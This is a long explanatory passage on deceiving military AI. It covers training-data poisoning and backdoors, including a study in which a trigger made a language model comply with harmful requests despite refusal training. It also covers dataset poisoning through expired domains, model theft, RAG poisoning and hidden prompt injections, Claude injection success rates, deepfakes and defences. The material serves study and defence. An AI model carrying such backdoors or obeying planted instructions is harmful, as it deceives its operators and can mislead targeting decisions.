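The simplest way to poison a model is to change the labels in its training data. Random changes do little; the radar network still scored 86 per cent with a fifth of its labels wrong. Concentrating the errors works better. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 pictures of tanks, 200 of which show a new camouflage net, and a bribed annotator labels those 200 as trucks. Only 2 per cent of the tank labels are wrong, but the model may learn that anything under that net is a truck. If the net is equally rare in the test pictures, the score for tanks falls by about two percentage points, which developers could easily attribute to chance.

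Anyone who looks at those 200 pictures will see tanks labelled as trucks. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every label is correct. The attacker takes a picture of a truck and alters it slightly, so that a person still sees a truck but the network's internal measurements resemble those for a picture of a particular tank. An honest annotator labels it "truck", and training teaches the network that those measurements belong to trucks. In the original 2018 version of this attack, the attacker had to know in advance which picture the model would misread. An army can't know what picture an enemy drone will take of its tank, so this version has little military use.

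A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker chooses a trigger and can show it whenever it suits them. The linear model used earlier to explain adversarial examples shows how it works. Suppose one input, t, is 1 when a yellow square is visible on the vehicle's roof and 0 when it isn't:

score for "tank" = score from everything else + w × t

The attacker adds training pictures of tanks with yellow squares, labelled "not a tank". Training lowers the weight on the yellow square until the model gives those pictures that label. If the weight reaches −5, a tank that normally scores 2 scores −3 with the square on its roof, and the model misses it. Without the square, the tank still scores 2. Ordinary test pictures contain no yellow squares, so the developers could test the model on a million of them without finding the backdoor.

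An adversarial patch has to exploit whatever weaknesses a model already has, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that a camera can make out from far away, such as a large, plain shape. The trigger can even be an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by something like a red car in the picture, which the attacker plants by changing only the training labels. But if an army puts a yellow square on every tank as a trigger, enemy analysts can see it too and may start to wonder why their drones ignore those tanks.

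### Sixty dollars of expired websites

For years, researchers studied the effects of poisoned data and mostly assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names have since expired, so anyone can buy one and put different images at the listed addresses.

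The researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60. They bought six expired domains for each of ten collections, served no pictures from them, and counted the visitors. More than 800 downloads went through addresses they controlled.

To test whether changing a few pictures could do harm, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the LAION-400M dataset, or one in every 400,000, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. As with clean-label poisoning, though, the researchers knew in advance which picture they were targeting.

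Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers add a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a developer can detect whether a picture has been replaced. Six of the ten collections adopted fingerprints, but three newer ones were released without them. Fingerprint checks also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Larger training sets may not dilute the poison, at least for language models, according to a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned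 document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

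The yellow-square example suggests one reason. Clean pictures have t = 0, so they don't affect w, however many there are. Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, though, so clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Gibberish is easy to measure but makes a poor weapon, because a staff officer would notice it at once. It could still disable a system at a bad moment. The main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model quietly recommend the wrong target. A separate test came closer to that danger. The researchers poisoned the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with such requests, and success again depended mainly on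 the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive realistic safety training. They also didn't test image models, so the figure of 250 can't be applied to a drone's target detector.

### Searching for backdoors

An army that buys a finished model may never see its training data. In 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA therefore started TrojAI, a program to look for backdoors by examining the model alone. NIST and other testers built large sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The tests began with image classifiers and later included object detectors, game-playing programs and language models.

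Weight analysis, one of two methods that emerged for detecting backdoors, checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method. In a common version, the software computes the smallest pattern that makes a model assign almost any picture to a given class, then repeats this for every class. If a pattern of 20 pixels made the model label almost any picture a "civilian truck", while every other class needed about 400, the tester would suspect that someone had planted the smaller pattern. The calculation resembles the design of an adversarial patch and takes a lot of computing power.

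But clean models can have such patterns too. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as pictures of cows that always include grass. The radar networks that identified tanks from the surrounding grass had learned a similar shortcut. A tester may therefore be unable to tell whether a suspicious pattern is sabotage or an accident. An enemy who finds the pattern can exploit it either way, so the distinction matters less to the army.

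Backdoor detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial work. Large language models are the hardest case because their possible triggers are so numerous and varied. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10²⁵ triggers of just five fragments, and a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Even when a tester finds a backdoor, no method is yet guaranteed to remove it without harming the model's normal performance.

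### No known military case

There is no well-known public case of a poisoned military model. Writing about AI models in general, Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought expired domains to poison two image collections, and found none.

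This is only weak evidence that armies haven't tried. A good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, detectors miss some backdoors, and a victim would have good reason to keep quiet.

Major Aaron Conti, a military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. He considers a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme the surest method, but also the riskiest. Conti gives no example of such an operation, and he concedes that poisoning would make misidentification more likely, not certain. He also acknowledges that the enemy might keep using the degraded weapon, and could blame the United States if it killed civilians.

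Practical obstacles may be a bigger deterrent. The attacker has to act months or years before the battle, without knowing whether the developers will use the corrupted data, and the backdoor has to survive every retraining. If each of four steps (selection, screening, retraining and showing the trigger at the right moment) had an even chance of success, the plan would work about 6 per cent of the time. Decoys are cheaper, and their owner can see whether the enemy shoots at them.

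### What captured drones contain

Attack drones often crash or miss without exploding, and both sides in Ukraine study the remains. When Ukrainian military intelligence opened a Russian V2U, a drone that searches for targets by itself, it found a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a commercial AI computer. The drone had only one GPS module, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). It probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, and it carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*.

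CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites a Ukrainian analysis that found no equipment for operator control in the V2U drones it examined. The two findings may describe different production batches, or the analysts may not have counted the modem as a control link. A single wreck is therefore not reliable evidence of how the whole fleet is equipped.

The same Nvidia computer was in a new-series Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that Ukraine shot down in June 2025. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that the drone also had an infrared camera and that its parts came from the United States and Iran.

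Russian engineers also dissect Ukraine's drones. One of two Russian intelligence reports on the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself, praised the quality of its circuit boards after a dissection, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), reposted as *Ukranian Drones*. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Russian volunteers wrote 100 pages on the Hornet and found Qualcomm processors in it. The volunteers also claim that Ukraine had studied captured Russian drone detectors and adapted the Hornet to evade them. Those detectors detect radio signals and don't use an AI model, but the claim shows how an army can benefit from captured equipment.

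Russia hasn't obtained the Hornet's software, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The article doesn't say whether encryption, erasure or crash damage kept the software from Russia, and a Ukrainian outlet would be unlikely to report a leak. The strongest public evidence that a captor can read a drone's software still comes from the unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia.

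### What a stolen model is worth

A list of target classes, like the one from Zaporizhzhia, is useful on its own. If it includes fuel tanks but not haystacks, the defender knows what to hide and what to imitate. Stored terrain images show which landmarks the drone relies on. Ukrainian drones store high-resolution satellite pictures for this purpose, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

With the model itself, the captor can calculate gradients and design white-box attacks. These may work only modestly better than attacks designed on a good substitute model, since the difference in RAND's small test was ten percentage points. The ability to test any deception in private is more useful in practice. Russian engineers with a working copy of the Hornet's detector could photograph one truck in 50 paint schemes, run the model on every picture, and paint the fleet in the scheme with the lowest scores.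 They could find out what works without calculating gradients or taking weeks of losses on the road.

An army that uses many drones should expect to lose a model eventually. If each flight has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the enemy a readable computer, the chance that at least one of 300 flights does so is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

All the drones usually run the same model, so one readable computer exposes the whole fleet.

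### Encryption, erasure and replacement

Encryption makes the stored model unreadable without a key. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so a drone that starts up without outside help must carry the key. Special hardware can make the key very hard to extract. Or the crew can load the key before launch into memory that goes blank when the power fails. Encryption doesn't hide the type of processor or camera, and if the captured drone still runs, the captor can put pictures in front of its camera and watch how it reacts.

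A drone can erase its model completely, but only if it detects in time that it is about to fall into enemy hands. A drone whose battery breaks loose in a crash can't erase anything. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, yet Russia has collected many Hornet remains. Those remains may contain no readable software, in which case the mode partly worked.

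Replacing a model frequently limits how long a stolen copy stays useful to the enemy. Suppose the enemy needs two weeks to analyze a captured model and then three weeks to repaint its trucks. If the army replaces its model every four weeks, the version the paint was designed to fool will be out of use before the trucks are ready. The paint may still work on the next version, because attacks often transfer between similar models. Replacement therefore protects an army best when the new model differs substantially from the old one in its training data or design.

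### Copying a model by asking it questions

Stealing a model by querying it is easiest when the answers are detailed. If a linear model with 1,000 weights returns exact scores, each query gives one equation, so 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal every weight and the constant term.

An enemy learns far less from observing a weapon, because each encounter shows only whether it attacked. Storing 1,000 weights at ordinary precision takes 16,000 bits, and each encounter reveals at most one, so the enemy would have to observe at least 16,000 encounters. At 300 a month, that would take more than four years, and the army would have replaced the model many times by then. Real networks have millions of weights, and the observations are unreliable, because a drone may ignore a truck on its operator's orders.

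An enemy can learn something useful without a full copy of the model. A few hundred encounters could show whether drones attack striped trucks less often than plain ones. Decision-support systems are more exposed than drones, because someone with a stolen account could submit thousands of queries. Anyone can query the public version of a commercial language model, and some of its weaknesses may carry over to the version an army uses.

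An enemy may not need to steal the model. If an army's detector started as an open-source model, an enemy who finds out which one can download it, train it on pictures of their own vehicles, and use the result as a substitute for the army's detector.

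## Can false or AI-generated data mislead military intelligence?

False data can mislead military intelligence because decision-support systems take in a lot of material that an enemy can write. An enemy who publishes false data where such a system will collect it doesn't have to poison the model before deployment or steal a copy of it. There are many examples of false data, but few in which it is known to have deceived a military system, and the most alarming incident of 2026 was apparently a mistake that no enemy caused.

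### Why each added source is another way in

In the Iran war, the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources, according to Klare. Defense One (2026) reports that the system also includes Anthropic's chatbot. Language models let small staffs use far more text than before. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes US Marines who used generative AI to search thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos from countries such as the Philippines and India.

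China is moving in the same direction. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which covered AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armies to combine secret sources with commercial and public ones, according to *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire. An enemy can post a fake photograph online much more easily than it can insert a false echo into a secret radar's data. Public data matter most when an army's own sensors are pointed elsewhere. A satellite may pass over a port only a few times a day, while a moving ship's transponder reports its position every few seconds. Between passes, the system has to rely on the transponder with nothing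 to check it against.

### Invented warships and real decoy flights

To prevent collisions, large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS doesn't verify that a message came from the ship it names. A crew can enter a false identity, a spoofer can use fake GPS signals to make a ship report the wrong position, and someone can send invented messages to the websites that collect AIS data.

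In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studied ship tracking for the environmental group SkyTruth, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from the United States, Russia and Europe. One set showed the British carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other ships sailing towards the Irish Sea, but a satellite image showed empty water. In June 2021 false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. Days later, the Defender did sail near Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. Nobody has publicly established who faked the tracks, and there is no evidence that any navy acted on them.

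Smugglers transmit false positions to hide their ships. The tanker Skipper was doing this and flying a false flag when US forces seized it off Venezuela in December 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Vantor's AI Helped Detect Iranian Tanker after it was Seized by USA*. Vantor, a satellite-imagery company, says its images and AI helped find the ship. Vantor has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because a false position on AIS, the ship-tracking system, doesn't hide a ship from a camera overhead.

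Aircraft transponders have the same weakness. Wang's *How a Chinese company said it used AI* describes how MizarVision analysed the movements of US refuelling aircraft during the 2026 Iran war to work out where bombers were going. Another Chinese firm, Jing'an, claims to have tracked more than 100 US warships by cross-checking ship and flight data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US officials are sceptical of what such firms can do.

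An air force that knows its opponent uses such data can fly aircraft to mislead it. In June 2025, before US bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, another group of bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy, and flight watchers reported their movements. The strike force flew east with little radio traffic. The decoy bombers were real, like the force that Ukraine sent to Sumy in 2024, and only their apparent purpose was false. Iran didn't fire at the strike force, but Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences, so we can't tell whether the decoy made a difference.

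### Satellite images and social-media posts

After a missile brought down the airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers nearby. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same area and concluded from differences in vegetation that Russia had misdated its images. Bellingcat also argued that someone had edited the images, based on patterns in the files. Image-forensics specialists criticised that method, so the vegetation is the better evidence.

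Generative AI makes images easier to forge. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues used it to make satellite images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, look like Seattle or Beijing. Getting a forgery to the right analyst is harder. Armies usually receive images from their own satellites or directly from a supplier, so a forger would have to break into a network. A fake that circulates online can reach analysts only as open-source material, and the next satellite image may show that it is false. A fake truck would be harder to disprove than a fake building, because a real truck could have driven away before the next image was taken.

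In March 2026, Iran used AI-generated images of the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in a disinformation campaign, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. US commanders were unlikely to believe that Iran had hit the ship, because they could check with its crew. They would have been easier to fool about an Iranian unit they couldn't see. Such fakes may also mislead the side that makes them if its commanders use social media to judge whether their missiles are hitting their targets.

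Automated systems can react to a false post before a person checks it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes, and many observers blamed trading programs that read the news. A missile strike prompted by a false report could not be reversed in the same way.

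### Text planted for language models

Many systems built on language models search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches to answer from. An attacker can exploit this by planting a text that ranks high in the search and contains a convincing false answer. In 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues published a method called PoisonedRAG. They planted five texts for each question in a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model received only the best matches.

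Zou and colleagues knew the questions in advance. An enemy often wouldn't, but some intelligence questions are easy to guess, such as which port a particular submarine is using.

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes Russian propaganda on a huge scale, is the best-known suspected attempt to mislead public chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of chatbot answers in their test repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. The two tests used different questions, so neither gives a general error rate.

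Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written little on the subject. This finding is reassuring for widely reported events, but much less so for intelligence work, which often concerns obscure villages, cargoes and units.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A prompt injection is planted text that contains an instruction, with or without a false fact. A language model receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the user's instructions from any in the documents. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work, some in white text on a white background. An army could leave behind a document with a hidden instruction to describe its supplies as plentiful. Intelligence staff are particularly exposed because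 much of what they read comes from the enemy.

Prompt injection can also leak data. In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A classified network with no outside connection would block that kind of leak, but a hidden instruction could still slant a summary produced on it.

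Anthropic has published some of the most detailed success rates, for its own Claude models:

| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude controlling a web browser, August 2025 | Without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| | With new safeguards | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One attempt | 4.7% |
| | Up to 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| | Up to 100 attempts | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, writing code | Up to 200 attempts | 0% |
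| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, operating a computer screen | One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| | Up to 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The rows come from different tests, so they show how much the task matters rather than a trend. A low success rate for one attempt can also be misleading. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

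An enemy planting documents rarely sees how the model responds, so it can't refine its attack as these testers could, but it could rehearse on a similar model. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

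In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

In the account relayed by Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely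 and found the error.

CNN's four anonymous sources all described the move to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon didn't comment. Three senators have asked for investigations, but the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

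Homeland Security News Wire adds that the cargo was supposedly going to Iran. Israel National News and Hindustan Times don't mention a destination in their accounts of CNN's report. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was actually carrying.

The incident appears to have been an error. None of these accounts suggests that China, Iran or anyone else planted false information, and none reports a forged manifest, which would make it deception. One source called the error an AI "hallucination", meaning that the model made something up. But we can't rule out, without seeing the manifest, that it listed a material with both civilian and nuclear uses.

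The claim was also easy to believe. According to Hilotin's *US forces seized Chinese cargo bound for Iran*, a US special operations team had boarded a ship near Sri Lanka in late 2025 and seized suspicious Chinese cargo bound for Iran. People are less likely to check a false report when it fits recent experience.

TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it isn't known what checks the report went through. The article also says that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, there would have been tens of such reports in that time. An enemy could try to cause the same kind of incident deliberately by planting just one false detail about a cargo.

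### Generative AI as the deceiver's tool

In recent wars, the clearest uses of generative AI for deception have been fake pictures and imitations of leaders. In March 2022, hackers broke into a television station's website and posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. The video looked stiff, and Zelensky quickly denied it. In June 2023, broadcasters in Russian regions near Ukraine carried a fake address in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law, and the Kremlin blamed hackers. Neither fake is known to have changed a military decision.

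Smaller forgeries aimed at a few people may be more useful. In 2025, an impostor used an AI-generated voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers. The same year, the South Korean security company Genians reported that North Korean hackers had used ChatGPT to make an image of a military identity card for a phishing email.

Faking radio traffic is an obvious next use for generative AI. Fortitude South needed trained operators to transmit for an army that didn't exist, and software could now write and voice thousands of such messages. But this is still mostly a proposal. Ukraine played voices through loudspeakers at Lyptsi, though Ryan and Singer don't describe them as AI-generated. Recorded Future (2025), which studied Chinese military writing, patents and procurement records, suggests only that Chinese counterintelligence "could apply" generative AI.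 In 2024 The Intercept reported on a US special operations document requesting technology to create convincing online personas, which shows interest but not use.

Generative AI could also invent a unit with soldiers, families, photographs and years of posts. Keeping such a history consistent is difficult. Suppose 50 invented soldiers each post three times a week for a year, and one post in 1,000 contains a mistake that an analyst could check, such as snow in a town that had none. That makes 7,800 posts and about eight mistakes. The chance of making no mistakes at all is

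0.999⁷⁸⁰⁰ = 0.04%

Real soldiers make mistakes too, so one odd post is weak evidence of deception. But more posts give the enemy's software more data to search for patterns.

AI may be more helpful in planning a deception. US doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, calls for central control so that every part of a deception is consistent with the rest. A language model could check the planned radio messages, online posts and vehicle movements for contradictions before the enemy notices them. Public accounts of recent wars don't establish that anyone has used AI this way.

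### Many posts or several channels

A thousand posts from one source are worth little more than one, while a few reports from independent channels can be very persuasive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an enemy brigade has moved to a certain town. Suppose also that each kind of report is five times as likely to appear if the brigade is there as if it isn't:

| Evidence | Chance that the brigade is there |
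|---|---|
| No reports | 5% |
| One social-media post | 21% |
| One post and 1,000 copies of it | 21% |
| One post, one radio intercept and one radar image, all independent | 87% |

Software that treats copies of a claim as independent evidence would rate the claim 87 per cent likely to be true after three posts and almost certain after ten, so a deceiver gains by posting more copies.

The independence of sources is hard to verify. Several ship-tracking websites may rely on the same shore receiver. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a summary of an opinion piece, warns that intelligence agencies may use the same underlying models and so appear to agree when they have all made the same mistake. The argument is sound, but the article gives no measured example. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot merged public information with intercepts, so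 officers reading the finished report may have thought two sources supported the claim about the cargo.

A deceiver can fake agreement between channels only by making every one match in time, place and detail, or by moving something real, as the United States did with its decoy bombers.

A large volume of false data is better suited to causing doubt. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes one wrong answer attractive. A flood of contradictory pictures can increase ambiguity even if nobody believes any of them.

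### Provenance records and fake detectors

A provenance record is information attached to a file that shows which device or program made the file and how it was edited. The main standard, C2PA, uses digital signatures that let software detect any change made since the file was signed. An army could require these records from its satellite suppliers, which would make it much harder to alter an image undetected on its way to the analyst.

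Provenance records are less useful for social media. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that the video wasn't real. Many genuine pictures have no record, so a missing one doesn't show that a picture is fake. Cameras can also be made to sign images they didn't take, and Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates in 2025 after a photographer did this with one of them. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the objects in a photograph are real, because a camera would sign a photograph of a wooden rocket launcher too.

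Detectors look for traces that AI generation leaves in a file. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online the year before. Compared with results on older test collections, a standard measure of the detectors' performance was about 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images. The detectors had learned from older fakes, so this is another example of distribution shift. Commercial detectors did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

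Some AI companies add a hidden watermark to the images their models make, which can catch a careless forger but not an intelligence service that runs its own model without a watermark. Image detectors can't help with a false AIS track, which is only a list of numbers, but analysts can check the track against what a radar or camera shows at that position.

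## How well can military AI be defended against deception?

Armies can make deception slower and more expensive, but no known defence stops all of it. Defences with mathematical guarantees cover only very small changes to an image or patches of a limited size, and many of the others fail once an attacker has studied them. Extra sensors, human checks and quick retraining work against more kinds of deception, though a good decoy can fool both a person and several sensors.

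### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. This is a minimax problem, in which one side tries to minimise what the other tries to maximise:

minimise over θ: the average, over x and y, of [ maximum over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and δ is an alteration that can't change any pixel by more than ε. For each picture, the computer first searches, usually by projected gradient descent, for the alteration that raises the loss L most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered picture. If the search takes ten steps, each picture needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

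The trained model is also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers often leave this cost out, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened models with conventionally trained ones. The attacked scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero:

| Test pictures | Largest change to a pixel (of 255 steps) | Most robust model, ordinary pictures | Most robust model, attacked pictures | Average accuracy lost by hardened models, compared with the same network trained normally |
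|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the best current figures may be somewhat higher.

Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. In an invented example, a normal model scores 90 per cent on ordinary pictures and 5 per cent on attacked ones, while a hardened model scores 82 and 60. The hardened model is better overall only if the enemy attacks more than about 13 per cent of the pictures.

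Even that calculation assumes that the enemy uses the kind of attack the developers trained against. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on one attack can make a model overfit to it. Resistance to one type of alteration also doesn't carry over well to others. Eight brightness steps are about 3 per cent of the range from black to white, while a white stripe on a dark truck can change a pixel by 70 per cent of that range. The scores in the table therefore can't be used to predict how well a hardened model would work against zebra stripes.

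### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing offers a proof. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published its standard form in 2019. The software makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, no alteration smaller than R can change it:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) converts the probability into a distance, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, because 99 per cent of a bell curve lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations above its middle. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary where the model changes its answer is 2.33 standard deviations away, so the cloud has to move that far before half the copies cross it. With σ = 0.5,

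R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16

To find the size of an alteration, we square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. A 50-by-50 colour patch contains 7,500 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, its size is

√(7,500 × 0.5²) = 43

The guarantee therefore covers a change of 0.5 to only five values, or less than two pixels, which is far too little to cover the patch. More copies wouldn't help much. Even if 100,000 noisy copies were all classified the same way, the software could certify a radius of only about 1.9, because it has to estimate p from a sample. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but it would also hide the details that distinguish a tank from a truck.

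Certified defenses guarantee that a model's output won't change as long as the change to its input stays within a certain size, called the certified radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this radius is typically smaller than changes a person couldn't see, and that the method needs a lot of computing power. The computing power required makes it a poor fit for a small drone.

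### Finding and removing patches

Other defences look for the patch. Most blank out or smooth the part of the picture that looks suspicious before running the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on pictures of pedestrians, with patches designed to hide people from 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors scored 31 out of 100 on average. The best defence, NutNet, raised this to 77 and took about 70 milliseconds per picture. PAD scored 76 but took about 30 seconds per picture, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover more than 800 metres.

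Patches that look like natural images, such as a dog, did much less damage, but most of the defences barely reduced that damage. Unfamiliar patches were a bigger problem. A defence called SAC scored 4 against a patch called AdvCloak, and 71 after retraining on a large collection of patches that didn't include AdvCloak. The same retraining raised another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22.

Some of the results come from a physical test with printed patches, but the test used an iPhone camera at distances of three to nine metres. PAD did worse in this test than on digital pictures because it often mistook people for patches. A striped truck could cause a similar error, since the stripes cover the whole vehicle and a defence that blanks them out would blank out the truck too.

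Some patch defences are certified, meaning that they come with a proof that they work under stated conditions. One of them, DetectorGuard, compares the detector's boxes with separate evidence that an object is present, and raises an alert if the detector seems to have missed something. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it reduces ordinary performance by less than 1 per cent. The proof covers only some objects, and only patches within a limit that the developers set in advance. In one of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a detector with DetectorGuard scored 69, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no proof.

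Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend a simpler precaution, running recognition models on each picture at several magnifications. A patch that fools a model at one scale is unlikely to fool it at all of them. They don't report how well this precaution works.

### Why published defences fail

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Other researchers have found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

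Many of these defences seemed strong because they disrupted the attacker's calculation. For example, one defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of 32 brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then change the pixels enough to move them to the next level. Researchers call this false protection gradient masking. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading AI conference relied on it. AutoAttack was developed in response to this problem, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the scores of many supposedly reliable models fell significantly under it.

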